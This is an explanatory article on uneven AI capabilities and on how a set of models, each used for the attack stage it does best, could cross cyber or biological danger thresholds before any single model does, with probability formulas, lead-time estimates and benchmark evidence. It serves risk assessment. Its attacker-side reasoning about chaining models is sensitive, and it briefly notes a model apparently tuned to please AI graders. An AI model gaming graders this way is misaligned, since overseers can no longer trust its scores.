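# Uneven AI capabilities and the combined frontier: when several models together cross a danger threshold before any one does

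## What does it mean for AI models to be uneven, and why does it matter for danger thresholds?

The composite frontier is the result that the available AI models would reach on a long task if each part went to the model best at it. The single-model frontier is the best result that any one model reaches on the whole task at the same date. The two differ because AI models are uneven, meaning that each is better at some kinds of work than others, and their strengths vary. The model that writes the best code may not be the one that plans best or knows the most biology. This gap matters for the study of AI misuse because serious harms, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, take many kinds of work. If different models are best at different kinds, a set of models could become dangerous before any one of them does.

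### Profiles and averages

Developers and outside testers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's capability profile is the list of its scores on each task. The table shows the profiles of three imaginary models, scored out of 100.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Recalling specialist facts | 50 | 90 | 70 |
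| Planning many steps ahead | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Reading diagrams | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

All three models average 70, as the last row shows, but only Model C scores 70 on every task. Models A and B are jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others, and each is strong where the other is weak. Taking the best score on each task gives 90, 90, 80 and 80, an average of 85, though nobody has built a better model. Model C doesn't raise that average because it isn't the best at any task.

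Researchers often compress real profiles in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the breadth of human ability.) The paper finds highly jagged profiles, with good results in areas that rely on knowledge and very poor results in long-term memory storage. It then reduces each profile to one number, 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor GPT-5. The rise is good evidence of general progress, but it doesn't show which of the ten areas improved.

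Even a single row of a profile is an average over many questions. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans points out that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much like it, and that rewording a question slightly can change the result. A user therefore can't tell from a score of 90 for writing code which tenth of the coding tasks the model will get wrong.

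### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers noticed that AI capabilities were uneven before they called this "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for perception, which people find effortless.

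The term "jagged" entered the research literature on AI in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues described an experiment with 758 management consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the details. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product-innovation exercise, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other exercise was a brand-strategy case with a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the right answer depended on clues in the notes. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, those with only GPT-4 70.6%, and those with GPT-4 and the introduction 60%. MIT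 Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* puts the average drop in accuracy for consultants using AI at 19 percentage points. GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed the clues, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

The "frontier" in that paper is the line between tasks the AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. GPT-4 and the paper's percentages are now out of date, but the idea spread. The related phrase "jagged intelligence" has a separate origin. According to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), Gans credits it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrates jagged intelligence with two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best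 model on a test of reading clock faces was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only GPT-4, so their experiment could locate that model's frontier but could not show whether a rival's was different. Later writers mostly made the same comparison, between a machine and people, and the first serious attempt to quantify jaggedness also relies on it.

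### The jaggedness profile and the jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. Its first step is to choose the rows of the profile. They discuss three kinds of row: cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, and the tasks for which people actually use models. Lists of cognitive abilities are short and principled, but a high score on "reasoning" may not carry over to any real job. Lists of practical skills are closer to real work and can run to thousands of entries.

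Raw scores on different benchmarks are not comparable, so the next step converts them to a human scale. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person, or than the average expert if the comparison group is experts. On some tasks, models are so far ahead of people that one value would outweigh the rest, so Morris and colleagues limit *z* to a range, for instance −3 to 3. The list of capped values is the jaggedness profile.

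The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of that list. With *N* tasks and a mean value of *z̄*:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z* − *z̄*)² ]

An index of 0 means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. Morris and colleagues call such a model smooth, whether it is very weak or superhuman. People are uneven too, but the index uses human performance as its baseline, so it measures only how the model's pattern of strengths differs from the human one.

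The worked example uses two tasks and two generations of Google's Gemini. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

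With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values of *z*. That distance is about 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives an index of 1.50, and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks and smoother, because it gained about one and a half standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 in mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two benchmarks, with good reason. A perfect score on the mathematics test would have given a *z* of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve there, and some of the smoothing may come from the test's ceiling. A model with perfect marks on both tests would still count as jagged, with an index of about 0.47, because a perfect score is further above the human average in mathematics than on the puzzles.

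### Unevenness within a model and differences between models

The index has a more basic limitation for the composite frontier, because it compares one model with people, while the composite depends on how models compare with each other. In the invented table, if people have the same average and spread on all four tasks, Models A and B have the same jaggedness index, since their scores are the same four numbers in a different order. Together they reach 85. If Model B were replaced with a copy of Model A, both models would be as jagged as before, but the pair would reach only 70, because the copy is weak on the same tasks. The indices of two models alone therefore don't show whether combining them gains anything, and the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is no evidence that Gemini became more or less like its competitors.

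Real models do seem to differ in which tasks they can do. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise, without a hint, what kind of problem an office task presents. The top model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, passed 61 tasks, and the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 47. GPT-5.4 passed 21 tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so together they passed 82. Of the tasks that at least one of them passed, both passed 31.7%. That share would have been 77% if GPT-5.4 had passed only tasks that Opus 4.6 also passed.

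There are two reasons to treat the 82 as a ceiling. First, it assumes oracle selection, which credits each task to whichever model passed it, but a real user has to choose a model before seeing the answers. Second, a model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so keeping the higher of two noisy scores tends to overestimate what the models can do, an error known as selection bias. *KWBench* notes that its low overlap does not rule out two models that differ only in overall strength, plus measurement noise.

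### Threat chains and hazard thresholds

Uneven capabilities matter for safety mainly because serious attacks involve more than one task. If an attack were a single task, the best model at that task would be the frontier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a sequence of phases, such as initial access to a network, that must all succeed. Such a sequence is a threat chain, and each of its parts is a stage. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so one weak stage can make the whole attack likely to fail. The stage that limits the chain most is the bottleneck stage.

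A jagged model working alone is therefore less dangerous than its best scores suggest. Morris and colleagues argue similarly that complex catastrophic acts rarely rest on one narrow skill, and that a rising and smoother floor of ability may be the sign that a model can carry out complex plans. This argument is sound for one model, but it is weaker if an attacker can take the bottleneck stage to a second model that is good at it, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the first model's floor to rise. The attacker does have to pass unfinished work between the models, and each handoff can lose information, time or quality.

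A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer, government or forecaster treats a serious harm as newly feasible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical.

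OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by two conditions, and a model that meets either one reaches it. The first is that the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits (ways of using software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal". On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development, and that it had assessed earlier models at High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

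Both conditions begin with "The model can", so on the natural reading, two models that could meet a condition only together do not meet it. The framework's April 2025 wording, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, is slightly less clear because its first condition begins with "A tool-augmented model". A model can call another model much as it calls a search engine or a calculator, and it is uncertain whether a rival company's model would count as a tool. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many company thresholds leave it unclear whether the company is assessing the model's raw capability or the model together with its circumstances, such as the user's skill.

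Suppose no single model can carry out a whole attack, but for every stage there is some model that can do it well enough. Has AI crossed the danger threshold? A company can reasonably answer no, since it can test and restrict only its own model, and that model falls short. A government assessing whether the attack is feasible has more reason to answer yes, if an attacker could get access to all the models and pass work between them without spoiling it.

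When the composite frontier crosses a danger threshold before any single model does, the time between the two crossings is its lead time. If the composite crossed in March and the first single model crossed in September, the lead time would be six months. During that time, every developer could truthfully report that its own model was below the threshold.

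## How can a combination cross a threshold that no single model crosses?

The chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of success at each stage, so a combination of models gains by using one model for the stages where another is weak. A few lines of arithmetic give the size and duration of its lead over the best single model.

### The chain formula

Anterola and colleagues write the chance that an attack succeeds as a product of stage probabilities. For a chain of *n* stages:

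*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the chance of completing that stage, given that all earlier stages succeeded. This condition makes the formula exact even when the stages depend on each other. The overall chance falls quickly as stages are added. Ten stages with a 90% chance each give a 35% chance overall.

*P* is only one part of a full risk estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that the steps of the attack succeed, and the damage a successful attack causes. If the other three factors stay the same, expected damage rises in proportion to *P*.

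### Why the composite is never worse

Write *p*(*m*, *k*) for the success rate of model *m* at stage *k*. The composite takes the best rate at each stage and multiplies, while the single-model frontier multiplies each model's own rates and then takes the best total. In symbols, where ∏ₖ means "multiply over all stages" and maxₘ means "take the highest over all models":

∏ₖ maxₘ *p*(*m*, *k*) ≥ maxₘ ∏ₖ *p*(*m*, *k*)

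No single model's product can exceed the composite's, because at every stage the model's rate is at most the best rate that any model has there. The two products are equal if one model is best, or tied for best, at every stage. They are also equal if there is a stage that no model can ever complete, since both are then zero.

A threshold might instead require a minimum success rate at every stage. That makes sense if an attacker can cheaply repeat a failed stage, because what matters then is whether any stage is out of reach. The measure in this case is the weakest link, and a similar inequality holds:

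minₖ maxₘ *p*(*m*, *k*) ≥ maxₘ minₖ *p*(*m*, *k*)

The left side is the composite's ability at its weakest stage, and the right side is the highest ability that any single model has at its own weakest stage. The two sides are equal if one model is best at every stage. They are also equal if all the models have the same weakest stage, because the composite can do no better at that stage than the best single model.

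Reliability engineers have known a version of this for decades. Kuiti, Hazra and Finkelstein (2017), in *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System*, start from Barlow and Proschan's classical result that attaching each spare part to the part it backs up is at least as good as building a second machine from the spares. Kuiti and colleagues check every pattern of working and broken parts and find none in which the second machine would help but the attached spares would not. If one working part is enough to keep the machine running, the two arrangements are equally good. *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021) gives computer-checked proofs of the corresponding results for parts with several levels of performance.

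### Three models and a 50% threshold

Suppose an attack has three stages, and a government considers it newly feasible once AI can complete it half the time. Three imaginary models have the same three success rates, but each model has them in a different order across the stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
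| Model C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Composite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

No model is close to the threshold, but the composite is well past it. The results are similar on the weakest-link measure, where each model scores 0.5 and the composite scores 0.9.

These figures assume one attempt at each stage, but extra attempts can partly substitute for extra models. If each model ran the whole chain separately and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 61% of the time without any handoff. Model A alone would reach 82% if it had three independent tries at every stage and could tell when it had failed. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of attempts fixed.

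Repeated tries by one model help less than they would if each try were independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian using data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When an agent tried the same task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A second model is useful to the extent that it fails on different tasks from the first.

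### From percentages to months

To turn the gap into a lead time, one needs to assume a rate of progress. Success rates can't rise in a straight line for long, because they stop at 100%, so it is easier to work with log-odds:

log-odds = ln[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ]

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 90% chance has log-odds of about 2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 90% chance only to 96%.

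Suppose that every model's log-odds rise by 1 a year at every stage. The table gives results for the three models above and for a milder case, in which each model has rates of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, again in a different order. Months count from the date of the scores.

| Stage rates | Best single model | Composite | Composite crosses 50% | First single model crosses 50% | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
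| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 10.2 months before | 9.4 months after | about 20 months |
| 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 42% | 51% | 0.5 months before | 3.1 months after | about 3.5 months |

The models in the milder case are still uneven, with each leading at one stage, but most of the lead time is gone. The choice of threshold makes much less difference. In the first case, the lead time is 18.5 months at a 10% threshold and 20 months at a 90% threshold.

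Some evidence supports assuming steady growth in log-odds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. It models each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability, so the score's log-odds rise linearly with capability. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, in a roughly linear trend. But each benchmark has its own slope, so the same gain in capability raises some scores much more than others. The rate of 1 a year at every stage is a round number chosen for the example.

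The choice of rate matters a lot because lead time is inversely proportional to it. At 2 a year, the lead time falls from 20 months to 10. At 10 a year, it falls to two months, or to 11 days in the milder case. Progress on long cyber tasks has sometimes been very fast. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed all 32 steps in none of ten runs, while its Mythos Preview, released in April, did so in six of ten.

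### What the lead time depends on

Model A is level with the leader at stage 1, 2.2 log-odds behind at stage 2 and 1.8 behind at stage 3. At the assumed rate of progress, those gaps are 0, 26 and 22 months. The lead time is a weighted average of the three, with more weight on the stages where Model A is more likely to fail. The lead time is such an average for any chain in which all the log-odds rise at the same rate. Under the weakest-link measure, only the largest gap counts in this example, so the lead time is 26 months whatever minimum the threshold sets.

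The lead time therefore depends on differences between models. If one model leads at every stage, all of its gaps are zero and so is the lead time, however jagged that model is. Ho and colleagues describe such a case with a statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability number, and so predicts that the model with the highest number will score best on every benchmark. A composite would then gain nothing, so any real lead time has to come from departures from this prediction. They did find some, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark.

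A shared bottleneck also shortens the lead time. If the first example had a fourth stage at which all three models succeed 20% of the time, the composite would succeed 15% of the time and each single model 5%, so the composite would still succeed almost three times as often. But neither could reach 50% until the models improved at the new stage, and by then the single models would have closed most of the gap at the other stages. The lead time would fall from 20 months to about 5. Under the weakest-link measure it would be zero, while under the chain formula it only approaches zero as the shared stage becomes much harder than the others.

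In the biological case, the available models may all be weak at the same stages. Anterola and colleagues place the current bottlenecks at stages that depend on physical work and hands-on skill, where language models help less than they do with information. If no available model helps much at those stages, choosing the best model for each of the others brings the combination only a little closer to the threshold. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening these barriers. A model or tool that was unusually good at a shared bottleneck would change the result.

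### Stages with alternative routes

Some stages can succeed in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues give initial access to a network as an example, since an attacker may get in by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw. They treat the acquisition and delivery stages of a biological attack in the same way. If an attacker can try every route and one success is enough, the stage fails only when all the routes fail. With two routes whose chances are *a* and *b*, and independent failures:

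*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Analysts who count only one route through a stage that has several will underestimate the danger. Alternative routes also reduce the advantage of combining models. Suppose one model succeeds 60% of the time by the first route and 20% by the second, and another model has the reverse pattern. Either model alone completes the stage 68% of the time, and the composite completes it 84% of the time. If the same two tasks were successive stages, each model would succeed 12% of the time and the composite 36%. The composite is therefore 3 times as likely to succeed as either model alone when both tasks are necessary, but only about 1.2 times as likely when either task is enough.

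The composite loses its advantage at that stage if the attacker can try only one route, because each model has a route that works 60% of the time and the composite has none better. Alternative routes make a chain more dangerous but reduce how much a second model can add.

### Are the stages independent?

The chain formula works even when the stages aren't independent, as long as each probability is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. Those probabilities are hard to get, and testers often measure each stage separately and then multiply the averages. Suppose a model faces three stages and completes each one 90% of the time against weakly defended targets and 30% of the time against well-defended ones. If half of all targets are of each kind, its average is 60% at every stage, and multiplying gives a 22% chance of completing all three. The true figure is 38%, because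 most of the attempts that survive the first stage are against weakly defended targets, which raises the chance of success to 75% at the second stage and 84% at the third.

A composite can also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating what the models can do together. Suppose Model A passes stage 1 on only half of the targets, and Model B passes stage 2 on only the other half. Each scores 50% at its stage, and multiplying the scores gives an estimated success rate of 25%. The actual rate is zero, because there is no target on which both stages succeed.

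The same difficulty affects the simpler assumption that every step of a long task carries an equal risk of failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on this assumption, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 690. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant risk for each minute that the task would take a person. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

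Anterola and colleagues found a large gap between estimated and measured success rates for cyberattacks. They took estimates for each phase of an attack from an earlier expert-based study, and these multiply to a success rate of 8.4%. For Mythos Preview, they use a rate of 60%, based on six successes in ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 26%. The two figures don't describe quite the same attack, since the phase estimates come from a ransomware scenario, and Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. The gap is a good reason to calculate both frontiers from the same stage scores. A composite built from those estimates could easily score below a single model's measured result, even though the inequality rules that out.

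A model's score on a stage can also change when that stage becomes part of a longer task. Zhao tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Accuracy also fell in three more experiments, one of them on a second model. In a follow-up on Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer input and little from the request for more steps.

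The effect may not be the same size in leading models attacking networks as in small models doing arithmetic. But if a similar effect occurs, a model that carries out a whole chain will do worse than we would predict from its scores on the separate stages. A composite might lose less performance if each model received only what it needed for its own stage, in which case the standard calculation would understate the composite's advantage.

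### Are handoffs free?

The chain formula uses Model B's success rate at stage 2 given that stage 1 succeeded. For the composite, the calculation assumes that B is as likely to succeed when it continues from Model A's stage 1 work as when it continues from its own. The inequality always holds for the numbers in the table, but an attacker can achieve the composite's success rate only if this assumption is true.

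The first example leaves some room for losses. Its composite needs two handoffs, and it stays above 50% as long as each handoff preserves at least 83% of the chance of success. In the milder example, each handoff would have to preserve almost 99%, so losses at the handoffs can erase a small calculated advantage. Experiments are needed to measure how much real handoffs reduce the chance of success. Handoffs can also help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used the progress of an earlier, different model and saved time and money.

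Handoffs also affect which assignment of stages is best. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that divide a sequence of steps between people and AI. In its model, a person has to check the AI's output at the end of each unbroken run of AI steps. Giving a step in the middle to a person splits the run and adds another check, so it can be cheaper to leave the step to the AI even if the person would do it better. The same reasoning would apply to several AI models if every change of model needed a check. An attacker would then do best to switch models less often than the composite assumes, and to use a weaker model at some stages.

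### Where does one stage end?

The composite also depends on how an analyst divides the attack. If the first example is treated as a single stage, the composite is 27%, the same as each model. If stages 1 and 2 are merged, Model B is the best at the merged stage, with 54%, and the composite rises to 49%. With three stages it is 73%. The models are the same in all three calculations, and only the last one crosses the threshold. (The 49% is also the most that an attacker could reach with just one handoff.)

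Splitting one stage of a chain into two leaves each model's overall result unchanged, because its success rates on the two parts multiply to the original rate. But the composite can use a different model for each part, so its success rate either rises or stays the same. Smaller stages also tend to have fewer test results behind them, which adds to selection bias.

There is no single natural way to divide an attack into stages. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of the AISI network attack into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone, while Anterola and colleagues report the average number of steps completed. The choice of stages also affects weakest-link thresholds. If a rule requires 80% success at every stage, a chain that succeeds 13% of the time could meet it when there are nine stages, and one that succeeds less than 0.1% of the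 time could meet it when there are 32.

*The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much models could gain if work were divided finely among them. The researchers gave 71 open models a large set of texts and credited each text to whichever model predicted it best. As models grow, their prediction error falls towards a floor, and the paper estimates that this floor is 43% lower for combinations chosen this way than for single models. Pairs of models from different families also did better than pairs from the same family, which fits the point that gains come from differences between models. But this method is oracle selection, which picks the best model for each text after seeing how well they all did, and the paper stresses that no working system could achieve it.

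Handoffs limit how finely a task can practically be divided among models. A chain of nine milestones has at most eight handoffs, and a chain of 32 steps has up to 31. If each handoff preserved 95% of the chance of success, eight would preserve 66% and 31 would preserve 20%. Stage boundaries are therefore most realistic where one model could pass on finished work that another can use. A composite score means little unless the analyst also reports how many stages and handoffs they assumed.

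## Why do different models lead on different tasks, and how different are they?

Combining models gains nothing unless they are good at different things. Models differ partly because developers train them differently and partly because testers measure them differently. But most of the variation in published scores comes from some models being better than others at nearly everything. The remaining differences matter most among the few top models, which are about equally good overall.

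### Training data and practice

A model tends to do well on tasks that resemble its training data. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* represents possible tasks as points on a line. Training data supplies the right answers at scattered points, and the model estimates the answers in the gaps between them, with a larger expected error in longer gaps. More data adds points and shortens the gaps, but if the points fall at random, long and short gaps shrink in proportion, so the model improves without becoming more even.

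Gans considers only one model, but the analysis extends easily to two. Suppose two models have the same number of known points, scattered independently, and a user can always tell which model has the shorter gap around the task. Choosing that model cuts the expected error by 37.5%. If both models had the same known points, choosing between them would not reduce the error. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since developers use much of the same public text but also collect their own data.

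After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by giving it tasks to practise and rewarding success, which is called reinforcement learning. This is easiest when a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that must pass tests. It is much harder to check whether a business plan is wise. Every developer faces this difficulty, so it tends to make all models uneven in the same way, which doesn't help a composite. Differences arise when developers choose different practice tasks.

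GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may show the effect of training on easily graded tasks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. However, a reviewer's impressions are weak evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

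### Product priorities

Companies also build models for different customers. The best evidence that this affects the models' strengths and weaknesses is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

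The first component was overall ability. The second gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch named it "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps. But the component was only borderline significant, and the models analyzed date from 2024 and 2025.

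Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger dataset. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark but worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

### Refusals

Safety measures that make a model refuse questions can also make it look less capable, if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers. A model that could answer 90% of questions correctly but refuses 30% of them at random would score 63%, below a weaker model that answers every question and gets 70% right.

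Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show how much a model's willingness to do a task can differ from its ability. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply to use it for research in those fields. If Mythos scored higher than Fable on a biology test, Fable's safeguards would be the likely reason.

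A scoring rule can also reward caution. Mowshowitz quotes results from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, whose GDPx benchmark includes a measure of alignment. Astra scored 37.6% on it and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Astra might have scored lower on a test that counted only finished tasks, because it stopped to ask.

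Refusals hinder misusers, so an estimate of present danger should take them into account. But if a composite gains at some stage only because one company's safeguards are weaker there, the gain is not evidence that the company's model is more capable, and it would disappear if the company tightened its safeguards.

### How the test setup can reverse a ranking

Testers run a model inside a harness, a program that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives models unfamiliar games whose rules they must work out by playing. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward notes that the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations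 so that the model can reuse earlier work.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, a result that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reported. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% on it, but reached 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The ranking depends on which figures one compares:

| Comparison | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
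| Both on the standard setup | 79% | 70.3% | Fable, by 8.7 points |
| Fable on the standard setup, Astra on the adapted one | 79% | 100% | Astra, by 21 points |
| The score ARC Prize lists for each model | 97.72% | 100% | Astra, by 2.3 points |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the setup. Fable's 97.72% is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from an adapted setup too. If so, the two models score almost the same when each has a setup adapted to it.

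ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for $19,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The harness made an even bigger difference to Astra's predecessor.

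A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how easily people can mistake an effect of the setup for a difference in ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the lead to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI replied that the standard harness, unlike its own products, discarded Sol's reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. It claimed that Sol beat Opus 5 with two settings that corrected this. ARC Prize answered, as The Decoder reports, that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

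A common harness is a reasonable way to compare models under the same rules, but it can favour models that suit those rules. An attacker has no reason to follow them, so a composite should credit each model with the best setup realistically available for it. Mixing setups, as in the second row of the table, can make a difference between harnesses look like a difference between models. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different.

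### One factor behind most scores

Benchmarks on very different subjects tend to rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Psychologists noticed a similar pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and explained it with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that raises all the scores together.

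The "Rosetta Stone" paper that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 applies this idea to AI. Its formula predicts a score from the model's capability number, *C*ₘ, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*_b, and slope, *α*_b, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard:

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*[ *α*_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b) ]

Here *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 published scores. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, OpenAI's o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common.

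One number per model predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explain 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 they explain 81%. In Epoch AI's principal component analysis, overall ability captured only about half of the variation, but the rest looked like noise apart from Claudiness.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested directly whether one factor is enough. The data came from a leaderboard of July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations that had all 12 scores. (A model tested at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.)

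Zhu first tested how many factors underlie the benchmark scores, using a standard rule that keeps a factor only if it captures more variation than the corresponding factor in random data. Only one factor passed, so the benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

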